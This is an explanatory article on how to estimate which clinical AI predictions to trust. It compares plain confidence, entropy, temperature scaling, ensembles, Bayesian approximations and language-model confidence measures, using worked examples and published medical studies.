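# How to tell which clinical AI predictions to trust: model uncertainty, distillation, ensembles and conformal prediction compared

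## What a trust estimate is and how it is tested

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that takes data about a patient, such as an X-ray or blood test results, and returns a diagnosis or the risk of a future event. Developers usually judge it by its average performance over a group of test patients. That average is little help to a doctor who needs to know whether the prediction for a particular patient is right. Several families of methods try to estimate how far a doctor can rely on each prediction. Machine-learning researchers study these methods under the names uncertainty quantification and selective prediction.

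A small mammography study contains the kind of error these methods have to catch. In *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, Lewis, Wells and colleagues (2026) gave the same 30 cases, ten of them cancers, to 35 human readers and their own AI model. On an earlier set of more than 900 cases, the model had exceeded 90% in both sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds) and specificity (the share of cancer-free women it clears). On the 30 new cases it beat the average reader, with a sensitivity of 80% against 63% and a specificity of 75% against 68%. But it gave one biopsy-confirmed cancer a score of 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the 0.16 average for cancer-free cases, while 22 of the 35 readers caught that cancer.

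The averages in that study are rough because it had only 30 cases, and the researchers chose the cut-off between "cancer" and "no cancer", 0.2, using the same cases they used to test the model. The model would have missed the cancer at every cut-off they tried, because its score of 0.087 was below all of them. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* (Loftus, Shickel and colleagues, 2022), a review of 30 studies, describes "rare but egregious errors" by models that typically perform well.

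The predictor is the model that reads the mammogram. A trust estimate is a number or label for one prediction that indicates how far a doctor can rely on it. The estimate that takes the least computation is plain confidence, the probability that a single model gives its top answer. If we treat the score of 0.087 as the probability of cancer, the predictor answered "no cancer" with a plain confidence of 0.913.

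A trust estimate changes what happens to a patient only once someone sets a threshold. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) write the rule with a predictor f, a trust estimate g and a threshold h. For a patient with data x, the system returns f(x) if g(x) is at least h. Otherwise it abstains and passes the case to a clinician, which is called deferral. Retention is the share of cases that the predictor still handles. Many papers call this coverage, but that word has a different meaning in conformal prediction. The threshold h determines whether the predictor or a clinician gives the answer, and it is separate from the cut-off that turns a score into a diagnosis. With plain confidence as the trust estimate and a threshold of 0.9, the system would have returned the wrong prediction for the missed cancer without a warning.

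### Selecting before training and selecting afterwards

A hospital can try to keep untrustworthy predictions away from patients by controlling the data, which Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization*, call data-centric selection. Before training, researchers remove blurred scans, doubtful labels or records with too many gaps. Once the model is in use, they can decline to run it on patients who do not meet the same criteria. Their running example is a breast cancer prognosis algorithm whose developers used only women's records. Men make up roughly 1% of cases, and a hospital could decline to run the algorithm for them. Such a rule is easy to state and audit, but someone has to name the group in advance. Goetz and colleagues point out that the patients on whom a model fails may not correspond to groups defined by sex, age or ethnicity, or may belong to a combination of several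 such groups.

In model-centric selection, software decides for each patient whether to trust the prediction, using either the predictor's own uncertainty or an additional model. A clinician handles the rest of the cases. Nobody needs to know beforehand which patients will be hard to predict, but safety then depends on a second set of calculations that must also be tested.

Goetz and colleagues sort methods for estimating model uncertainty roughly into three groups. Bayesian and approximately Bayesian methods treat the numbers inside the model as uncertain and measure how much the prediction varies across plausible values of them. Ensemble methods train several models for the same task and compare their answers. Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another model or an ensemble, the teacher. They call conformal prediction orthogonal to all of these because it can be added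 to any predictor. It returns a range or set of possible answers designed to include the true one at a chosen rate. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors flag inputs from a different distribution than the training data. Goetz and colleagues place these between data-centric and model-centric methods because a detector can stop an unfamiliar scan before the predictor runs.

The grouping is useful, but it has no separate category for plain confidence, which Goetz and colleagues mention only to warn that deep neural networks can be overconfident. The grouping also barely covers separate models that learn to check the predictor's answers. Any comparison should include both, especially plain confidence, which takes no extra work to obtain and is the baseline every other method has to beat.

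### Two sources of doubt

A prediction can be uncertain because the possible outcomes are about equally likely or because the model has too little information. Kompa and colleagues illustrate both. They drew 1,000 random resamples from a public set of heart disease records, fitted a logistic regression to each, and compared the models' risk estimates for two patients. The first patient's estimated risk was 55%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points across the 1,000 models, and the second's was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15.3 points.

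The models mostly agree on the first patient, but the diagnosis is still uncertain. If the 55% is accurate, about 55 of every 100 patients with the same recorded features have heart disease. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much training data there is, because similar patients have different outcomes. The second patient's 65% is unstable, because training on a different sample of records could easily have produced 50% or 80%. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data or knowledge and would shrink with records from more patients like this one. Plain confidence reflects only the single predicted probability, so it would rank the second patient's prediction as slightly safer, while a method that measures the spread would flag that patient first.

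The same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the type of model and the features it receives, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. For example, *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, a 2026 study of patients with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, reported 18 cancers found after a negative mammogram, at a median of 239 days. The tool had given eight of those mammograms a low risk score. If some of the tumours left no trace on the mammogram, more mammograms would not have helped, and the uncertainty is aleatoric for a model that receives only mammograms. But magnetic resonance imaging found nine of the 18 cancers, so part of that uncertainty would have been removable for a model that also received those images. Loftus and colleagues add that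 noisy data make a model harder to fit, so aleatoric uncertainty also increases epistemic uncertainty.

### Three ways in which patients can change

Trust estimates matter most when patients differ from those in the predictor's training data. Any such difference is called a distribution shift. We write x for the inputs, such as the image, and y for the outcome, such as cancer.

In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs x changes, but the relationship between x and the outcome y stays the same. A second hospital may have older patients or different typical laboratory values, but patients with the same inputs still have the same risk.

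In label shift, a disease becomes more or less common, but sick and healthy patients each look the same as before. Sensitivity and specificity then stay the same, but the chance that a positive result is correct changes. In the test by Lewis and colleagues, a third of the cases were cancers, and the model flagged eight cancers and five cancer-free cases, so 62% of its flags were correct. Suppose the same model screened 1,000 women, five of whom had cancer. It would flag four of the women with cancer and about 249 without it, so less than 2% of its flags would be correct.

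The remaining possibility, often called concept shift, is a change in the relationship between inputs and outcome. The breast cancer algorithm may be an example. Goetz and colleagues expect it to do worse for men, partly because the disease arises differently in them, so the same tumour measurements might imply a different outlook. They did not measure this, and the scarcity of male patients makes the shift both dangerous and hard to measure.

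*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) tested a hip fracture detector from Adelaide on X-rays from Stanford. The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here equals the chance that a randomly chosen fracture scores higher than a randomly chosen intact hip. It fell only slightly, from 0.994 to 0.980. But the cut-off of 0.62, which had caught 95.5% of fractures in Adelaide, caught only 75.0% at Stanford, and it had to be lowered to 0.0001 to catch more than 95% again. Fractures made up about half of both test sets, so prevalence does not explain the drop. The model still ranked fractures above intact hips almost as well, but the scale of its scores had changed. The Stanford set had only 81 images, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is too wide to ignore, because a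 model that had outperformed five radiologists missed ten of 40 fractures at the original cut-off.

### Scoring a trust estimate

The distinction between order and scale also applies to the measures researchers use to score trust estimates. The table shows a made-up example with ten patients, small enough to work by hand. The predictor says whether each patient has a disease, and plain confidence is the trust estimate. Patients are listed from the most to the least trusted prediction. The last column gives the error rate if the predictor handles that patient and everyone above, and a clinician handles everyone below.

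| Patient | Predictor's answer | Plain confidence | Truth | Prediction | Error rate down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no disease | 0.99 | no disease | right | 0/1 = 0% |
| B | disease | 0.98 | disease | right | 0/2 = 0% |
| C | no disease | 0.97 | no disease | right | 0/3 = 0% |
| D | no disease | 0.96 | disease | wrong | 1/4 = 25% |
| E | no disease | 0.95 | no disease | right | 1/5 = 20% |
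| F | disease | 0.94 | disease | right | 1/6 = 16.7% |
| G | no disease | 0.93 | no disease | right | 1/7 = 14.3% |
| H | no disease | 0.92 | no disease | right | 1/8 = 12.5% |
| I | disease | 0.91 | no disease | wrong | 2/9 = 22.2% |
| J | disease | 0.90 | no disease | wrong | 3/10 = 30% |

With no deferral, the predictor makes three errors in ten predictions. Deferring J lowers the error rate among the remaining nine to 22.2%, and deferring I as well lowers it to 12.5%. Deferring H, G, F and E removes only correct predictions, so the error rate rises to 25%, because patient D's confident error is now one of four predictions instead of one of eight. Deferring D as well lowers the rate to zero, with three patients left. D's error is like the missed mammogram, because a trust threshold defers it only after deferring every case with lower trust.

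The AURC, the area under the curve of error rate against retention, summarizes the ranking in one number, and lower is better. Here it is 0.141, the average of the ten error rates in the last column. A perfect ranking, with all three errors at the bottom, would have scored 0.065. Researchers also report single points on the curve. For example, *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of retinal screening models, reports the error rate at 90% retention and the largest retention that keeps the error rate within 5%. In our example, these are 22.2% and 30%.

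AUROC can also score the ranking if it measures how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, instead of sick patients from healthy ones. Pairing each of the seven right predictions with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. All seven right predictions have more confidence than I and J, and three of them have more than D. The trust estimate therefore orders 17 of the 21 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. Random ranking would score 0.5 on average. This version of AUROC is not affected by the number of errors, whereas AURC rises with the predictor's overall error rate, so a poor AURC may mean poor ranking or a poor predictor.

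Neither measure looks at whether 0.95 means 95%. Probability calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is a separate matter, and the usual summary of it is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of patients:

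ECE = Σ (patients in bin ÷ all patients) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

With ten equal bins, all ten patients fall into the bin from 0.9 to 1.0. Their average confidence is 0.945 but only 70% of the answers are right, so the ECE is 0.245, which is bad. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the result can change with the choice of bins. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of disease and the outcome, which is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease. Patient D has the disease but a predicted probability of only 0.04, which adds (1 − 0.04)² = 0.92 to the sum, while patient A adds 0.0001. The average over the ten patients is 0.258. The Brier score improves with better calibration, and also when probabilities move towards 1 for patients with the disease and towards 0 for those without it.

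A second predictor ignores all information about individual patients. Because three of the ten have the disease, it gives everyone a risk of 0.3 and answers "no disease" each time, so it also makes three errors. Its confidence is always 0.7 and it is right 70% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. But every patient has the same trust estimate, so the predictor can only choose at random which patients to defer, and its expected error rate on the rest stays at 30% however many it defers.

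| Measure | Overconfident predictor | Base-rate predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate without deferral | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.245 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.258 | 0.210 |
| AUROC, right against wrong (higher is better) | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.141 | 0.30 |

The base-rate predictor has the best ECE and Brier score but is useless for finding errors. Gillis and Trappenberg describe such a method as "well calibrated yet uninformative".

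Calibration still matters, because it lets a hospital set a threshold from the penalties for errors and deferrals alone. Kompa and colleagues describe a scheme in which a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a deferral a smaller penalty, α. If confidence is calibrated, the system should defer whenever the chance of error, one minus confidence, exceeds α. With α = 0.25, it should defer when confidence is below 0.75. The overconfident predictor then defers no patients, and its three errors give a total penalty of 3. The base-rate predictor defers all ten patients, for a total of 2.5. The lowest total, 1.5, comes from keeping the overconfident predictor's ranking and moving the threshold to between 0.91 and 0.92, which defers patients I and J. Finding that threshold requires patients with known outcomes, and testing it fairly requires patients other than these ten. Labelled data can therefore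 correct a badly scaled confidence score, but no rescaling can make the base-rate predictor rank patients, because it gives them all the same confidence.

The same divergence occurs in real data. Jebeli and colleagues collected more than 242,000 photographs of the retina from 32 datasets. One of their models, a general-purpose image network, had an ECE of 0.045 for diabetic retinopathy and 0.171 for glaucoma, so it was much better calibrated for diabetic retinopathy. But its AURC was worse for diabetic retinopathy, at 0.167 against 0.078 for glaucoma. Some of that difference arose because the model separated sick from healthy eyes better in glaucoma (AUROC 0.908 against 0.792). Even so, anyone who chose the safer application by calibration error would have chosen diabetic retinopathy, where more errors remained after deferral.

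### Where the approaches part

Advocates of the different methods disagree on four questions. The first is whether the methods that need more computation are worth using. Training an ensemble of five full networks takes five times as much computation as training one, which is justified only if the ensemble ranks errors better than plain confidence does.

The second is whether the warnings still work when patients or hospitals change. Goetz and colleagues warn that a trust estimate may then fail on the same patients as the predictor. A good AURC on patients from the training hospital does not show whether the warnings will work after such a change.

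The third question is about conformal prediction, which guarantees an error rate on average over all patients, under assumptions about how they resemble earlier ones. Critics question how useful that average is for one patient or a small group. The fourth question is whether flags improve care. All the measures above count a deferred case as solved, but a clinician still has to look at it and may get it wrong.

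## The case for using the model's own confidence

A neural network that classifies patients computes a probability for every possible diagnosis before it returns the most likely one, so plain confidence requires no extra computation. A hospital that uses it as a trust estimate does not have to train and test a second model, and can use it even with purchased software, as long as the software displays the probability. If the probabilities are calibrated, one minus plain confidence is the chance that the top answer is wrong, and no other way of combining the same probabilities can rank errors better. A more elaborate method can improve on this ranking only by adding information that these probabilities lack.

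### Confidence and entropy

The last layer of the network gives each diagnosis a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to 1:

p(diagnosis k) = exp(z for k) ÷ Σ exp(z for each diagnosis)

If the logits are 2 for pneumonia, 1 for heart failure and 0 for neither, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In a network of this kind, plain confidence is the largest probability, here 0.67, and its technical name is the maximum softmax probability.

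Predictive entropy uses all the probabilities instead of only the largest:

H = −Σ p ln p

Entropy is zero when one diagnosis has all the probability and highest when every diagnosis is equally likely. In the example it is 0.83, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three diagnoses.

With only two classes, such as "cancer" and "no cancer", entropy and plain confidence always rank patients identically. If the plain confidence is c, which lies between 0.5 and 1, the other answer has probability 1 − c and the entropy is H = −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c). The slope of this curve is ln((1 − c) ÷ c), which is negative whenever c is above 0.5, so entropy falls as confidence rises. Deferring patients by either measure therefore selects the same patients at any level of retention and gives the same AURC. The two are effectively one method for a yes-or-no prediction, even if a study lists them separately.

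With three or more classes, plain confidence and entropy can rank predictions differently. Suppose one patient has probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and another has 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. Plain confidence ranks the first patient's prediction as safer (0.50 against 0.48). Entropy ranks it as less safe (1.04 against 0.83) because three diagnoses remain plausible instead of two. Plain confidence is the better guide for catching wrong top answers if the probabilities are calibrated. Entropy suits a clinician who wants to know how many diagnoses remain plausible.

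### Temperature scaling

Networks often give probabilities that are too extreme. Temperature scaling corrects this with a single number, the temperature T. Developers divide every logit by T before applying softmax, and choose the T that makes the true outcomes of held-out patients most probable. The probabilities move closer together when T is above 1 and further apart when it is below 1.

With two classes, plain confidence after scaling is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d ÷ T)), where d is the gap between the two logits and T is the temperature. A patient with a larger gap has higher confidence whatever T is, so scaling changes the confidence values without changing how patients rank. With more classes, each patient's top answer stays the same, but two patients can swap places in the ranking because a high temperature adds more probability to several unlikely classes combined than to one strong alternative.

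For the ten made-up patients in the previous section, the best temperature is close to 3. At T = 3, patient A's confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.82 and patient J's from 0.90 to 0.68. Average confidence falls from 0.945 to 0.73, close to the 70% of predictions that were right. The Brier score improves from 0.258 to 0.195, which is better than the 0.210 of the predictor that gave everyone the same risk. The AURC stays at 0.141 because the ranking of patients by confidence does not change.

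The new scale also makes the threshold rule work. With the same penalties as before, deferring below a confidence of 0.75 now keeps patients A, B and C and defers the other seven. The total penalty falls from 3 to 1.75, close to the best possible 1.5. (Fitting and testing on the same ten patients flatters the result.)

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a single number, T, so it never moves a two-class probability across 0.5. The hip fracture detector that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested needed a cut-off of 0.0001 at Stanford, and no temperature would have raised a fracture with a score that low above 0.5. Correcting this requires shifting the logits as well as shrinking them.

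### Predicting on altered copies

Test-time augmentation also uses the existing network but runs it several times. The software makes altered copies of the patient's image, for example slightly rotated, cropped or brightened, and the network predicts on each one. The average of the predicted probabilities replaces the single prediction, and their spread gives another estimate of how far to trust it. If a network gives a lesion a cancer probability of 0.92 on the original image but 0.60, 0.45, 0.88 and 0.70 on four copies, the average of all five is 0.71, and the high confidence on the original was partly due to incidental features of the image, such as its angle, crop or brightness.

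The method needs no retraining, but running the network on five copies takes about five times the computation of running it on one. The alterations also have to leave the diagnosis unchanged. Mirroring is harmless for a photograph of a mole, but in a chest X-ray it puts the heart on the wrong side. If the network makes the same mistake on every copy, the spread is small and the method gives no warning.

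### The objection from overconfidence

The usual objection to relying on a model's own confidence is that networks are often confident and wrong. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *CURA* that fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general model to a particular task, often makes this worse. When they fine-tuned a model to predict death within seven days of leaving hospital, its uncertainty scores clustered near zero.

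Defenders of plain confidence reply that deferral only requires ranking patients correctly, and the ranking can be good even when the confidence values are poorly calibrated, as it was for glaucoma in the retinal benchmark of Jebeli and colleagues. But some confident errors are ranking errors, such as Patient D's, which is still fourth from the top after temperature scaling.

Changing the order requires new information or new training, and Wang and colleagues chose the latter. Their main experiments used BioGPT, a language model trained on biomedical text, which they adapted to estimate the probability of an event such as death from a hospital note. They fine-tuned it on notes from MIMIC-IV, a single-centre research database. Then they froze it, trained several small classifiers on its output and averaged their probabilities. They added two terms to the ordinary training penalty for wrong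 probabilities.

One of these terms links the model's uncertainty about each patient to its chance of error. Let a be the probability the model gave to what happened, and let u be the entropy of its prediction, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The penalty is −(1 − a) ln u − a ln(1 − u). For a patient with a predicted risk of death of 2%, u is 0.14. The penalty is 0.19 if the patient lives and 1.92 if the patient dies, so the penalty for a confident mistake is about ten times that for a confident correct prediction. The other term finds the training patients with the most similar notes and pulls the predicted risk towards the share of those patients who had the event. It has the most weight where their outcomes were mixed.

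For seven-day mortality, the AURC fell from 0.008 to 0.002 and the Brier score from 0.032 to 0.015, compared with ordinary training of the same classifiers. For death within 30 days, the AURC fell from 0.024 to 0.009. The AURC improved on all five tasks, but only from 0.007 to 0.006 for discharge within 12 hours. Most of the gain for seven-day mortality came from the term for individual patients, which by itself lowered the AURC to 0.003.

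For seven-day and 30-day mortality, CURA's Brier scores are worse than those of a predictor that gives every patient the same risk, equal to the overall death rate. Only 0.88% of patients died within seven days, so this predictor would score about 0.009, against CURA's 0.015. For 30-day mortality it would score 0.028, against CURA's 0.038. This is probably because the training penalty weighted the rare deaths more heavily than the survivals, which inflates predicted risks. CURA therefore seems to have improved the ranking considerably but only partly fixed a calibration problem that the training may have created. Wang and colleagues compared CURA with an ensemble and a Bayesian approximation, and it had a better AURC than both on every task, but a comparison with a simple rescaling of the baseline's probabilities would also have been useful.

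They also measured false reassurance, the share of patients with the event for whom both predicted risk and uncertainty were below 0.1. CURA had the lowest rate on four of the five tasks. But an uncertainty below 0.1 corresponds to a predicted risk below about 1.3%, so a model could get a rate of zero just by never predicting a risk that low. A fairer test uses each model for the same share of patients, starting with its least uncertain predictions, and counts the events it misses. CURA missed fewer events over most of the range of shares.

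### Reading confidence from a language model

In that study, BioGPT returned one probability for one event. A chatbot writes free text, so its confidence is harder to locate. At each step, the model computes a softmax over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next, so each token in the answer has a probability. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. Because the product shrinks as answers get longer, researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which here is about 0.71. Both numbers depend on the wording as well as the medical content. If a model splits its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", each phrase can have a low probability even though the diagnosis has a high one.

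Another approach is to ask the model how certain it is. In the two-step version, the model answers the question, then a second prompt shows it the question and its answer and asks for a certainty score. This method doesn't require access to the model's token probabilities, which many companies do not release. But the score is generated text, so it is not guaranteed to match the token probabilities or the error rate.

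Semantic entropy measures how much a model's repeated answers to a question differ in meaning. The user asks the model the same question perhaps ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Software groups the answers that mean the same thing and computes the entropy of the groups' shares. If seven answers name one diagnosis, two name another and one names a third, the entropy is 0.80. If all ten agree, it is zero, even if all ten are wrong. Grouping by meaning prevents synonyms from counting as different answers, but the method requires repeated runs for each question, ten in this example.

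In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) compared these estimates on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from eleven clinical specialties. They tested ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and shuffled the answer options so that a preference for, say, option A would not count as knowledge. Semantic entropy did best overall, and most estimates from a single run did poorly at both ranking and calibration. Stated confidence tended to be more reliable in larger models.

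For two models that write out their reasoning before answering, DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B, Testoni and Calixto also tried a signal that takes less compute. They counted the tokens, self-directed questions and occurrences of the word "Wait" in the reasoning. They then fitted a linear regression on 40% of the questions and used it to turn the three counts into a confidence score for the other 60%. The AUROC in the table measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones.

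| Trust estimate | Runs per question | AUROC, DeepSeek | AUROC, s1.1 | ECE, DeepSeek | ECE, s1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 1 | 0.661 | 0.735 | 0.168 | 0.159 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 1 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.097 | 0.128 |
| Counts from the reasoning | 1 | 0.793 | 0.769 | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.837 | 0.861 | 0.051 | 0.065 |

The ECE columns favour the regression because it learned its scale from labelled answers, while the other estimates were used without temperature scaling. The AUROC columns give a fairer comparison, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, which rescaling does not change. On AUROC, the reasoning counts clearly beat token probabilities for DeepSeek but not for s1.1, and semantic entropy is ahead for both models.

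The study also has the clearest case of good ranking with bad calibration. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the best AUROC with semantic entropy but was among the worst calibrated. It answered only about 51% of the obstetrics and gynaecology questions correctly, yet an earlier version of *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) reports an AUROC of about 0.93 for it on those questions. A clinician could have used its warnings but would have received a great many. On questions about procedures and operations, Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a model specialised in medicine, was the most accurate at 71.5% but had the worst ranking and the worst calibration. A hospital would therefore have to test a trust estimate on the kind of question it plans to ask.

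Agreement among repeated answers did much worse on real patients' records. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Clinical Outcome Predictions with (Large) Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, both now old models, on records from a Stanford dataset of 6,739 patients. They translated the codes in each record into sentences and asked yes-or-no questions about ten outcomes, such as transfer to intensive care or a new diagnosis of hypertension within a year. They divided these tasks into three groups and drew 100 records for each group. Each model answered every question five times, and the entropy of the five answers measured its uncertainty. When GPT-4 handled one task at a time, the AUROC for detecting its errors ranged from 0.34 for heart attack to 0.69 for anaemia. On five of the ten tasks it was below 0.5, the score for random ranking. Pooling both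 models' answers raised the range to between 0.40 and 0.85.

Part of the trouble is that five yes-or-no answers can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the estimate has three possible values and most patients tie. The kind of question probably matters more. When a model lacks the answer to an exam question, its guesses tend to vary. But the outcome for a patient with a 20% risk is uncertain however good the model is. If the model answers "no" all five times, the entropy is zero, yet the answer will be wrong for one in five such patients. Repeated answers can therefore miss aleatoric uncertainty that a single well-calibrated probability would show. The study is weak evidence against the method in general, though, because GPT-4 was such a poor predictor. Its AUROC for predicting anaemia was 0.20, far enough below chance to suggest a systematic fault, such as the model interpreting the question in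 reverse.

RadLE (Radiology's Last Exam), a set of difficult scans from a laboratory at Ashoka University in India, is a tougher test for newer models. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza, 2025) reported that radiologists got 83% of the original version's 50 cases right, compared with 45% for trainees and 30% for GPT-5. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for Google's new model, and an average of 57% over three runs at a setting that allows more reasoning.

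Those scores counted only right answers. RadLE 2.0 (July 2026), described in The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, also tests stated confidence. Sixteen models diagnosed 200 cases and rated their confidence from 0 to 4, or answered "I don't know" for zero points. A right answer given with high confidence earns full points, and a wrong one loses as many. If an answer gains s points when right and loses s when wrong, and the chance of being right is p, the expected score is ps − (1 − p)s, or (2p − 1)s. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score whenever it is more likely right than wrong. That threshold is lenient for medicine, where a wrong diagnosis can do more harm than a right one does good.

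Even so, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, well ahead of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 758. Several models would have scored much better if they had answered "I don't know" more often. Open-weight models and those built for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with high confidence. The ranking also depended on the measure. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the models, almost level with the radiologists, but Claude Fable 5 scored highest when confidence counted, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at recognising which cases to hand to a human.

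## The case for measuring disagreement: Bayesian approximations and ensembles

Plain confidence comes from one trained model, but the same patient records could have produced many others. If a developer trains a network twice, changing only the random starting values of its parameters (also called weights), the two networks usually fit the training patients about equally well. The hospital's choice between them makes little difference for a new patient if both predict a 10% risk of death, but if one predicts 10% and the other 60%, the training data did not contain enough information to determine that patient's risk. Bayesian approximations and ensembles use this disagreement to estimate how much to trust a prediction.

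In *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019) trained 200 recurrent neural networks, a design that reads a record in time order, on intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. The networks had the same design and training patients, and differed only in their random seed. They performed almost equally well overall, with a mean AUROC of 0.862 for predicting death in hospital and a standard deviation of only 0.003, and they were well calibrated. Yet for some patients, the networks' predicted risks spanned as much as 57.5 percentage points.

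That figure is an extreme, because it comes from 200 networks and the patients they disagreed on most. But the disagreement also affected decisions. Dusenberry and colleagues gave each network its own cut-off, chosen to catch 70% of deaths, and compared the resulting yes-or-no predictions. The networks all made the same prediction for one of the plotted patients but split on another. The second patient's prediction would therefore have depended on which network a hospital happened to install. The seed also mattered for groups of patients, since networks that did better for men tended to do worse for women (a correlation of −0.44).

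### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Entropy gives a way to separate disagreement between models from doubt that all of them share. Suppose M models each give a patient a set of probabilities. Write p_m(y) for the probability that model m gives to outcome y, and p̄(y) for the average over the models. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average:

H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(y) ln p̄(y), summed over outcomes

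The expected entropy is the average of the models' separate entropies. To find the difference between the two, replace the first p̄(y) in the formula by the average it stands for:

H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σ Σ p_m(y) ln p̄(y), summed over models and outcomes

Subtracting the expected entropy, −(1/M) Σ Σ p_m(y) ln p_m(y), leaves the mutual information:

MI = (1/M) Σ Σ p_m(y) ln(p_m(y) ÷ p̄(y))

For each model, the sum over outcomes is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the average. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Mutual information is therefore zero when all the models agree, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. It is also the average amount by which uncertainty about the outcome would fall if we learned which model was right. The expected entropy is the uncertainty that would remain. Researchers therefore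 use expected entropy to estimate aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

Take two made-up patients, K and L, and five models:

| | Patient K | Patient L |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risks | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Average risk | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total uncertainty (nats) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Expected entropy (nats) | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0 | 0.29 |

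A nat is the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms. For patient L, a risk of 0.1 or 0.9 has an entropy of 0.33 nats and a risk of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69, so the five entropies average 0.40. The remaining 0.29 of the total entropy comes from disagreement.

Both patients have the same average risk, so the average alone cannot distinguish them, but their uncertainty has to be reduced in different ways. If the five models are right about patient K, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and only a new measurement, such as another blood test, could reduce it. For patient L, training on records from more patients like L should bring the models' predictions closer together.

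Mutual information is a poor guide to whether to defer these two patients. Both predictions are no better than a coin toss, so a clinician should see both patients, but a system that deferred by mutual information alone would rank patient K's prediction among its safest. If the averaged probabilities are calibrated, they are still the best guide to which top answers are wrong, for the same reason as with a single model. Mutual information adds an explanation of why a prediction is uncertain.

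### Treating the weights as uncertain

In ordinary training, the developer looks for one good setting of the weights. A Bayesian treatment keeps every setting and gives each a probability. It starts with a prior, p(w), which describes how plausible each setting w is before training. It then multiplies the prior by the probability of the training outcomes under that setting. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, the result is the posterior, p(w given the data). The prediction for a patient with data x is the average over all settings, weighted by the posterior:

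p(y given x and the data) = ∫ p(y given x and w) p(w given the data) dw

Suppose a network has only three possible settings, equally plausible beforehand, and the training outcomes are twice as probable under the first as under each of the others. The posterior probabilities are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the three settings give a new patient risks of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, the prediction is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.45. With more records, the posterior probability of one setting would approach 1 and the disagreement would disappear, as epistemic uncertainty should.

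A real network has millions of weights, so nobody can compute the integral exactly. Practical methods replace the posterior with a simpler distribution and average predictions over a limited number of draws from it.

Variational inference gives each weight a bell curve, with a mean and a standard deviation, instead of a single value, so training has to fit twice as many values. Training minimises the sum of two penalties. One is the usual penalty for giving low probability to the observed outcomes, averaged over random draws of the weights. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the bell curves and the prior, which stops the curves from narrowing unless the data justify it. To make a prediction, the software draws a set of weights, runs the network, and repeats this perhaps 200 times.

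Dusenberry and colleagues found a version that needs less computation, using bell curves only for the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or code in a patient's record. This network had 7.22 million parameters, compared with 6.16 million for each of the 200 ordinary networks in the ensemble. For the four patients they plotted, its predictions had a spread similar to the ensemble's, which is weak evidence that the two methods agree in general. The widths of the bell curves did follow a sensible pattern. They were narrowest for common words such as "the", and some of the widest were for rarer words such as "anesthesiologist", which appeared only 220 times in the training set.

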